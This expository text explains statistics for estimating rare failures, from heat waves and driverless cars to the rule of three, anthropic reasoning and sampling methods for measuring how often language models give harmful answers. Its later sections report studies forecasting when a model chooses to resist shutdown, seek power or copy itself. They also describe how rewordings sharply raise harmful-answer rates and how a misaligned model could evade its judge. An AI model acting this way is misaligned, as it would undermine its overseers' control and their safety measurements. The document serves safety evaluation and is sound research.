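Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used this to study week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest. They ran 400 simulated summers in PlaSim, a fairly simple physical climate model. Suppose 100 of the runs end in a heat wave above some temperature, but each counts as a thousandth of a run. Together they count as 0.1 runs out of 400, so such a heat wave happens about once in 4,000 summers.

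The hard part is knowing which runs to copy. An older approach copies runs that are already hot, but many heat waves develop from weather that looks ordinary a week or two earlier. In this test, the older approach produced no heat waves worse than the once-in-a-century level, falsely suggesting an upper limit. Lancelin and colleagues instead trained an AI weather model on 100 years of PlaSim output. At each stop, it makes 100 forecasts for every run, and the runs with the hottest average forecast get the most copies.

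The 400 guided runs closely matched the results of 50,000 ordinary ones, even for heat waves expected only once in tens of thousands of years. Without copying, 400 runs were accurate only for heat waves expected at least once every 50 years or so. For once-in-10,000-year heat waves, the method was generally about 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, though for France the gain in precision was closer to 10 times.

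Each of these heat waves comes from a complete physical simulation, altered only by tiny random changes that separate the copies. Lancelin and colleagues also found that air pressure patterns before and during the heat waves were similar to those in the ordinary runs. These checks show that the method is faithful to PlaSim, but Lancelin and colleagues leave open how accurately PlaSim represents the real climate.

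### When the simulator has the same bias

A generated disaster is only as credible as the simulator that produced it. A simulator trained on safe data is a particular problem because it has the bias that the generated disasters were supposed to correct. If a developer used Vista to look for crashes, most dangerous paths would appear safe, and the driving program under test would look better than it is.

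Searching harder does not solve this, because a search also finds the simulator's mistakes. Qu and colleagues describe the problem for planning programs, which choose the path with the highest predicted value and so tend to pick one the model overrates. Suppose ten paths are equally good, and the model is equally likely to overrate or underrate each, independently, by the same amount. The chance that the chosen path is overrated is then 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. Similarly, a search through thousands of scenes for the worst crash is likely to find one whose severity the simulator exaggerates. Constraint learners that generate variations on an expert's path have a similar problem.

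The heat wave study suggests that a learned model can usefully guide a search even when it is unreliable about extremes, provided that a more trustworthy simulator determines what happens. Lancelin and colleagues also ran their AI weather model on its own for 50,000 summers, and it got the frequency of heat waves wrong even for events expected once every decade or so. Yet its forecasts were good enough to decide which PlaSim runs to copy.

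Traffic has no equivalent of PlaSim, because nobody has equations for what a frightened driver will do, so evidence from outside the simulator matters more. Qu and colleagues suggest that a test track with a safety driver could replace their simulators, as long as the mistakes are recoverable. Track tests would show how a real car behaves when it brakes late, but data on the crash itself would still have to come from a simulation or a real accident.

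## What a history without failures says about the failure rate

Sometimes the only evidence available is a count of trials without failure, with no simulator to search and no expert to learn from. This count limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. The *zero-failure bound* is the highest failure rate compatible, at a stated confidence, with a run of failure-free trials.

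### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and quotes it from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley. By this rule, a surgeon who has performed 50 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of about 6%.

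The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that gives no severely harmful answers to 10,000 test queries. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so if it then answers a billion queries a day, the test can't rule out 300,000 harmful answers a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take three billion test queries without a failure, or 4.6 billion at 99% confidence. A single failure in n queries raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need nearly 60% more queries to reach the same limit. Graded risk scores can reduce the number of queries needed, but only with further assumptions.

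The limit assumes that the queries are independent. If the 10,000 queries are 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and all the rewordings of a question succeed or fail together, there were only 100 trials and the limit is 3%. The test queries also have to resemble the ones that users will send. The count has to start again if anything relevant changes, such as when the model is updated or users discover a way around its safeguards. If the grader notices only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles.

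Even when all of this holds, the limit applies only to the average failure rate across all queries. If 1% of queries are about medicines, the test contained about 100 of them, and the failure rate on that subject could be as high as 3%. The limit also doesn't describe the kinds of failure that remain unseen.

A clean run can also result from survivorship bias. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 3,000 queries each, and every version fails slightly more than once in 1,000 queries on average. Each version has a little under a 5% chance of finishing its test without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is roughly 60%. If the developer publishes only that test, readers will calculate an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is too low.

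### How far a driverless car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the bound to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the time of the report, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

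The figure of 275 million miles is the best case because it assumes no deaths. A fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would still have about a 26% chance of at least one death over that distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure that rate to within 20%. Injury rates can be tested in far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher.

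Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The published percentages imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is a large difference even allowing for chance.

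Waymo had no such crashes in three areas and reports a 100% reduction for each, but the bound shows how much weaker the evidence is where the cars have driven less.

| Area | Miles driven | 95% limit, crashes per million miles | Human rate | Chance of a clean run at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 | less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
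| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

Los Angeles is clear. Austin just passes at 95% confidence and would fail at 99%, while Atlanta has too few miles to settle anything.

The death rate also remains uncertain. Waymo's total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo does not report deaths separately, so we can't assume that these miles were free of deaths. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance. A fleet with only one death would have a 95% upper limit of about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate.

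The assumption of unchanged conditions also holds only loosely for these figures. Waymo combines miles from all its software versions, so a dangerous fault in the newest one might not show up in the total. The comparison covers surface streets in places with hardly any snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Estimating the failure rate on a motorway in a blizzard would require separate data.

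### The Bayesian version

A 95% limit does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below it. If every model a company builds is bad, the few that pass a test by luck are bad too. To get a probability for the rate, we need a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. Bayes' rule then gives

probability of p after n clean trials ∝ prior probability of p × (1 − p)ⁿ

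If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the expected failure rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2). Other priors also look neutral, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that supposedly uninformative priors can give conflicting advice when nobody has seen a failure. The table applies three priors to the chatbot with 10,000 clean queries and a billion queries a day from users.

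| Prior | Expected failures per day | 95% limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 | 50,000 | 190,000 |
| All rates equally likely, then a million clean queries to a predecessor that the tester believes is equally safe | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The prior matters so much because a clean run is almost no help in distinguishing between failure rates well below 1/n. A model that fails once in a million queries has a 99% chance of passing the test, and one that fails once in a billion has a 99.999% chance. A tester who considered these two rates equally likely before the test should consider them almost equally likely after a pass. If there had been ten failures, the two neutral priors would have given expected rates within 5% of each other, because the data would have ruled out rates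 much too low as well as rates much too high.

Winkler and colleagues warn that using the upper limit as the estimate, to be safe, can backfire in later decisions, and say that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, suppose an old drug causes a severe reaction in 1% of patients and a similar new one has caused none in 100. The upper limit for the new drug is 3%, so a doctor who uses it as the estimate will choose the old drug, even though the limited evidence favours the new one. The strongest argument for using the upper limit is that a developer who wants to release a product can easily be candid about a prior that is far too optimistic.

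### Ultra-low failure rates

Aviation regulators usually want failures that could bring down an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by the rule of three, a thousand aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340 years, or three billion flight hours in total, without such a failure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish rates this low. A Bayesian calculation shows why. If all failure rates are equally plausible at the start, the chance that a system with t clean hours gets through another s hours is

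t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. A more optimistic prior raises these chances, but then nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior, as with the chatbot's predecessor. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Strigini defends RAND's conclusion on similar grounds, for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

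Engineers often have other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed later, uses this evidence without requiring a complete prior. The engineers state one belief they can defend, and the calculation then takes the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

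Suppose they are 90% sure that the system has no faults of the relevant kind. The prior that gives the lowest chance of another t clean hours puts the other 10% on a failure rate at which the system has a 49% chance of getting through t hours. That rate is low enough to fit the clean record but high enough to make a failure in the next t hours a real risk. With this prior, the chance of another t clean hours is still 97%, compared with 50% in the earlier calculation. The chance of never failing is at least 90%, because a clean record can only strengthen the belief that there are no faults.

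The method can also work with a weaker belief. If engineers are 90% sure that a car is at least ten times as safe as a human driver, the worst case is a 90% chance that it is exactly ten times as safe and a 10% chance that it is slightly worse than a human driver. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. This takes about 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. But if the engineers are only 50% sure, it takes 300 million, so a belief that weak does not help.

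This answers Littlewood and Strigini's argument well when there are sound reasons for the initial 90%, as there may be for a short program with a proof. It is much less convincing for a large neural network, for which nobody can write a complete specification of safe behaviour. Trials without failures also can't check the 90% very well, since a system with a rare fault would probably produce the same record.

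### When failure would have left nobody to count

Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction has been constant, the rule of three puts its upper limit at about 1 in 67,000. But people can only do this calculation if humanity has survived, so the limit may be too low.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that records of the most destructive events are unreliable because only survivors can look back on them. In its example, a period of history has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 200 such worlds, 100 have no eruption and 100 have one, but only 10 of the second group survive. The calculation is then Wald's selection formula applied to worlds instead of planes. Only 10 of the 110 surviving worlds, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, so the true rate is 5.5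 times the rate survivors see.

If nobody can survive an event, no surviving world has one in its history, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. They use this to challenge a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because higher-energy cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. They object that we would not be here to observe that record if one of those collisions had destroyed the Earth.

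Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that isn't biased by our own survival. If something often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because planets that formed late would seldom last long enough for observers to evolve. The Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such events happen at most once in a billion years.

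Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that no correction is needed, because survival is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose life has survived eleven periods with exactly one eruption, and we want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 or 1/11. As before, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1/2 | Chance if the rate is 1/11 | Favours |
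|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survives | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. Survivors of frequent eruptions tend to find few in their past, but such survivors are rare, and the first row accounts for that. The combined odds are exactly the same as if we ignored survival and counted eruptions like heads in a series of coin flips. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay, reached the same conclusion with an analogy about the colour of the sky.

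Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whether or not life on Earth had survived, so she can treat its long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are unlikely. Jack, on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about Earth's history. They differ only in who they are, which seems irrelevant to how likely fatal eruptions are.

However, the number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions, and philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Someone who didn't know which person they were, and then found out, would have some reason to favour histories with fewer people. Their conclusions therefore depend on whether they match their beliefs to the known chances before or after finding out. Thomas argues that they should do it after, because otherwise even ordinary reasoning about a coin would depend on how many people its result brings into existence. He accepts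 that this step is controversial.

The shadow argument is most convincing if there are very many planets and observers take billions of years to evolve. Some planet will then survive long enough at almost any rate of disaster, and only planets that survive will have observers. This makes the Earth like the one model version out of twenty whose clean test the developer published. Thomas holds that the relevant evidence is that this particular planet survived, which is unlikely if disasters are common. The disagreement is largely about whether we may use that fact or only the weaker fact that some planet survived.

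*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* works through a case in which nuclear war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending humanity, with both equally likely at first. People who find that humanity survived should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. This holds even under the self-sampling assumption, where people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in their world. But the example has only one civilisation in each universe, so it doesn't answer the argument from many planets.

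Thomas has the better argument on the evidence of a single planet, and the limit of 1 in 67,000 holds for natural risks. It does not apply to nuclear weapons or other recent inventions, which have existed for far too little of those 200,000 years. Scientists can avoid the dispute for some natural hazards. Ćirković and colleagues note that astronomers now estimate the danger from asteroids mainly by searching for those near the Earth, rather than by counting old craters.

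## Estimating how often a language model produces rare harmful outputs

The zero-failure bound uses only the number of trials and the fact that none failed. Testers can measure a language model more finely because they can ask it the same question thousands of times. The model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities, so its answers vary. It may refuse a harmful request 5,000 times and comply on the next attempt.

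The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model answers one query harmfully once in 50 attempts and another once in 50 million. A test that samples one answer to each query will probably find no harm in either, but the first will produce harmful answers within days of release. The elicitation probability replaces the pass or fail result with a graded measure of how close each query comes to failing.

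### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, without any of the usual tricks for getting around safeguards. For each query, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers at random, and another language model, the judge, scored how harmful each one was.

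| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is an increase from 5 queries to about 232. Sampling more can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more once each query was sampled over 1,000 times.

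With so many answers, even a very accurate judge could produce results like these by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries. However, for 82% of queries, the judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 answers. If false alarms are equally common for every model, they affect at most about one answer in 50,000 and would explain no more than 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

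### Forecasting the worst query

Repeated sampling measures the risk of only the queries tested. After release, users will send far more queries, and the worst of those may be much more dangerous than the worst one tested. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, provides a way to extrapolate. Its central theorem is that as a sample grows, the distribution of its largest value, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, describes the largest value when the tail of the underlying distribution shrinks exponentially, so that each equal step upwards makes higher values rarer by the same factor.

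Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to elicitation probabilities. They first convert each query's probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extrapolating it can never produce a probability above one. They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. For high scores, the share S of queries that score above ψ is then approximately

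S(ψ) = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

where μ and β are constants. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = −(ψ − μ)/β

The highest score among n queries is roughly the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n therefore gives

ψ(n) = μ + β ln n

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the top score. Converting back to probabilities produces a power law:

−ln p(n) = e^(−μ) × n^(−β)

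Jones and colleagues find the constants by fitting the straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, these are the top 1%.

For example, suppose the highest probability p that any single query produces a harmful output is one in a million among 100 queries, and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. The power law predicts that −ln p will fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

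| Number of queries | −ln p for the top query | Score ψ | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly yield no harmful answers. But the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

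The tail may not be of the Gumbel kind. Jones and colleagues base that assumption on an analogy with training, where a model's error falls along a power law as developers use more computing power. Searching for the worst of ever more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar pattern. Whether the pattern holds has to be tested for each behaviour.

### How accurate the forecasts were

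Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all seeking information that a model should withhold. They split the queries into small evaluation sets and large simulated deployments, then compared the forecast for the worst query with the actual highest probability in the deployment. They tested two Claude models, each before and after safety training.

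In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. Checking thousands of forecasts therefore took little computation. But a harmful answer can take many forms, so the chance of one fixed sentence may be far below the chance of any harmful answer.

In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the Gumbel method's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of evaluation and deployment size, 72% were. The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its predictions about the tail depend mainly on ordinary queries. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, overestimating the risk is usually better than underestimating it.

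They also forecast the share of queries whose probability of producing the target sentence was above some threshold, in cases where the evaluation set had given little or no sign of such queries. Finally, they forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment would be the target sentence. That chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 probability of producing the sentence, the chance is 63%.

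The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last two rows cover the model's choices to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
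| Misuse: chance of at least one target sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

In the first row, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was still 1.7, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer with a single forecast can't easily tell which group that forecast belongs to.

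To test forecasts of misaligned choices, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for its own use. They combined these with 107 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist a temporary shutdown for an update, and forecast which prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the misaligned option. The errors for the worst prompt were much smaller than those for misuse, but the probabilities were also much larger, which leaves less room for a forecast to be wrong by a large factor. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the Gumbel method did about as well as the baseline. A model's choice between two written options may also poorly predict what it would do as an agent with real tools.

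A smaller experiment came closer to measuring actual harm. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When this probability was below 50% in the evaluation set but above 50% in the deployment, the forecast was also above 50% three quarters of the time. These deployments had at most 10,000 queries, so the extrapolation was shorter than in the main tests.

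### Importance sampling

The obstacle to wider use is the number of answers needed to measure elicitation probabilities by sampling. Angell and colleagues' test used more than three million answers per model, and even 10,000 answers per query are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when an output is rare enough, an estimate from ordinary samples will almost certainly be zero.

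*Importance sampling* is the technique that Uesato and colleagues used to estimate how often their simulated humanoid fell: sample where the event is common, then give each result less weight. For a language model, the samples come from a *proposal model*, an altered copy that gives harmful answers more readily. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing answer x and q(x) is the proposal's, the estimate from k answers is

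(1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers

Suppose a query has two possible harmful answers. The original model writes answer A with probability 0.00002 and answer B with probability 0.00008, so the true risk is one in 10,000. The proposal writes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.4. Each A has a weight of 0.00002/0.1 = 0.0002, and each B has the same weight, 0.00008/0.4 = 0.0002. In 1,000 answers from the proposal, about 500 will be harmful, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which equals the true risk. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful answers.

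Angell and colleagues made their proposals by altering the models' internal activity to make the models refuse less often. A proposal that differs too much from the original model produces erratic weights, so they blended the altered model with the original and searched for the blend that gave the most stable estimates. They then used the same proposal for every query in the benchmark.

Importance sampling matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 answers. It also worked for behaviour that does not start with a harmful request, such as sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and hallucination, where it makes up facts. In tests with 20 leading questions for each, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for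 sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues' reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers per query, and a harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing among them. They left out queries where the reference value was zero. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and the experiment does not show whether estimates that low are right even to within a factor of 1,000.

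### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

To check their estimates, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, chose events whose probabilities they could calculate independently. In most of their tests, the event is a given word appearing in a short text. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary, even the words it doesn't pick, so the researchers can add up a word's probabilities without waiting for it to appear. If a word has a probability of two in 100 billion at each of 50 steps, its chance of appearing is about one in a billion. Averaging these sums over many ordinary texts gives an accurate reference value.

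They propose training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, using events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. The method matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with less than 1/800 of the computing power, including the power used to train the copy. For events down to one in a billion, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. The method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which explores by changing a text a little at a time, found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

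The efficiency gain shrank when an event could happen in more complicated ways. When the event was three given words all appearing, in any order, the method was at best 11 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. For the more common combinations, it was less efficient than ordinary sampling because of the training it required. Harmful answers are probably more like these combinations than like a single word, since they can be phrased in so many ways.

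Another approach uses no proposal. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but copy unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. They adjust the weights to compensate, much as the heat wave researchers did with simulated summers. They choose which answers to copy by grouping the answers, at first by the model's internal activity and later by a harm score.

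The gains over ordinary sampling were modest. For toxic stories with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version needed roughly half as many samples. A version that relied on the harm score throughout needed more than twice as many as ordinary sampling, because it is hard to predict from the first few words of a story how it will end.

Liu and colleagues also retested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples in each of three categories of harm. Its estimates were wrong by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for Liu and colleagues' own method. But in the first two categories, the proposal used in the retest gave harmful answers less often than the original model did, when a proposal is meant to give them more often. The errors may therefore be due to the difficulty of setting up the method rather than its accuracy when set up well. Harmful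 answers were also fairly common in those two categories, at 2.6% and 3.8%, so ordinary sampling would have done well there.

All these methods hold the query fixed and look for rare answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead studied how often a random input makes a model choose one particular output, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In their tests on very small models, methods that searched for such inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Their own method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more.

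### Harmful answers that the proposal misses

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original can. In practice, it also has to produce them often enough. For the earlier query with two harmful answers, a different proposal might write A half the time but B only once in 10,000 answers. A sample of 1,000 answers then has a 90% chance of containing no B, in which case the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true risk. If B appears once, its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 0.0008, eight times the true risk.

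The more likely of these results is also the more dangerous, because nothing about it looks wrong. The sample contains about 500 harmful answers, all with the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual checks on the weights miss the problem too, since they can use only the answers that appeared. The sample therefore has survivorship bias again, even though it was designed to avoid it.

A partial remedy is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when it applies importance sampling to test questions instead of answers. If a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, no sample can have a weight above 10. This limit keeps a single sampled failure from dominating the estimate, but it does not make the overlooked failures easier to find.

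A proposal can also become outdated when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues built proposals for very toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate how often the model produced stories that met a looser definition of toxicity. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58% because the proposal had concentrated on the worst stories and seldom produced milder ones. Samples from the original model do not have this problem.

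### Errors by the judge

A judge's false alarms limit how low the estimate can go. If one answer in a million is harmful but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. More samples will reduce the random error but not this bias. Missing half of the harmful answers would, by itself, only halve the estimate.

Missed answers are a serious problem if the judge always misses the same kind. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. The estimate for that kind of harm would be zero no matter how many answers were sampled. A search for key terms, like the one in Jones and colleagues' smaller experiment, also misses harmful answers that use other words, and it flags harmless answers that contain the terms.

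### Rewordings

Even an accurate elicitation probability describes only one wording of a question. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. In one case, rewording a query raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, while hardly changing the meaning.

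Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the risk, so Angell and colleagues checked the result with 100 ordinary answers to each original query and to its worst rewording. On a subset of 100 queries, the share with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who estimates a one-in-a-million risk for a query therefore learns very little about the risk when users word the same request differently.

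One response is to treat the rewordings as a population and forecast its worst members. Angell and colleagues made such forecasts from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and checked them on the rest. If 1% of the tested queries have a probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The forecasts were accurate, but because the split was random, nearly every question must have had rewordings in both parts, so the new queries closely resembled the tested ones. This calculation also gives a chance of zero for any threshold above the highest probability in the test, so estimating the chance of exceeding such a threshold requires fitting a curve to the tail of the distribution.

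### Too few points in the tail

The Gumbel method relies on ten values, and the highest of them vary a lot from one evaluation set to the next. If the top query among 1,000 in the worked example had a probability of one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. Jones and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets roughly halved the error for the share of dangerous queries, though a developer with that many sets could combine them into a larger one.

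A small test may not reach the tail. The ten highest scores among 100 queries are the top 10%, which may follow a different pattern from the top 0.001%. Forecasts for the worst misuse query were off by an average factor nearly five times as large with 100 evaluation queries as with 1,000. More data within the tested range cannot rule out a change in the pattern beyond it, and in other fields real events have departed from tails that had fit the earlier data well.

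Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set. A service that receives a billion queries a day handles a million times as many in that day as a 1,000-query test. They argue that forecasting for such a service requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked a forecast for a deployment that much larger than its evaluation set.

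### Queries from a different source

Like the zero-failure bound, the forecast assumes that the queries after release resemble those in the test. This was true in the misuse experiments because the same language model wrote both sets from the same instructions, but queries in real use may not resemble the test queries.

A small change in the queries users send can make an accurate estimate far too low. Suppose a test correctly puts the average risk at one in 10 million, or 100 harmful answers in a billion queries. Then someone publishes a wording that produces a harmful answer 20% of the time, and one query in 10,000 starts to use it. The same number of queries now produces about 20,000 harmful answers. A larger sample of the old queries would not have predicted this increase, because the estimate was already correct for those queries.

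Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, then updating the forecast as new queries arrive. These updates should catch a gradual change while the highest elicitation probabilities are still rising, but they give no warning of an attack that works the first time anyone tries it.

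## Near misses as evidence about disasters

Nobody can repeat a shuttle launch or a reactor emergency 10,000 times, the way testers can repeat a question to a language model. But in ordinary use, shuttles and reactors come close to disaster far more often than they reach it. These near misses can provide evidence about disasters that have never happened, as long as someone can work out how likely each one was to end badly.

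### The near-miss equation

disaster rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

The *conversion probability* is the probability that a near miss becomes a disaster. Suppose 40 cars a year slide through an icy crossing and one slide in 2,000 ends in a fatal crash. The crossing then has 40/2,000 = 0.02 fatal crashes a year, or one every 50 years. From ten years without a crash, we could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate is probably below 0.3 a year, which is 15 times the rate calculated from the slides.

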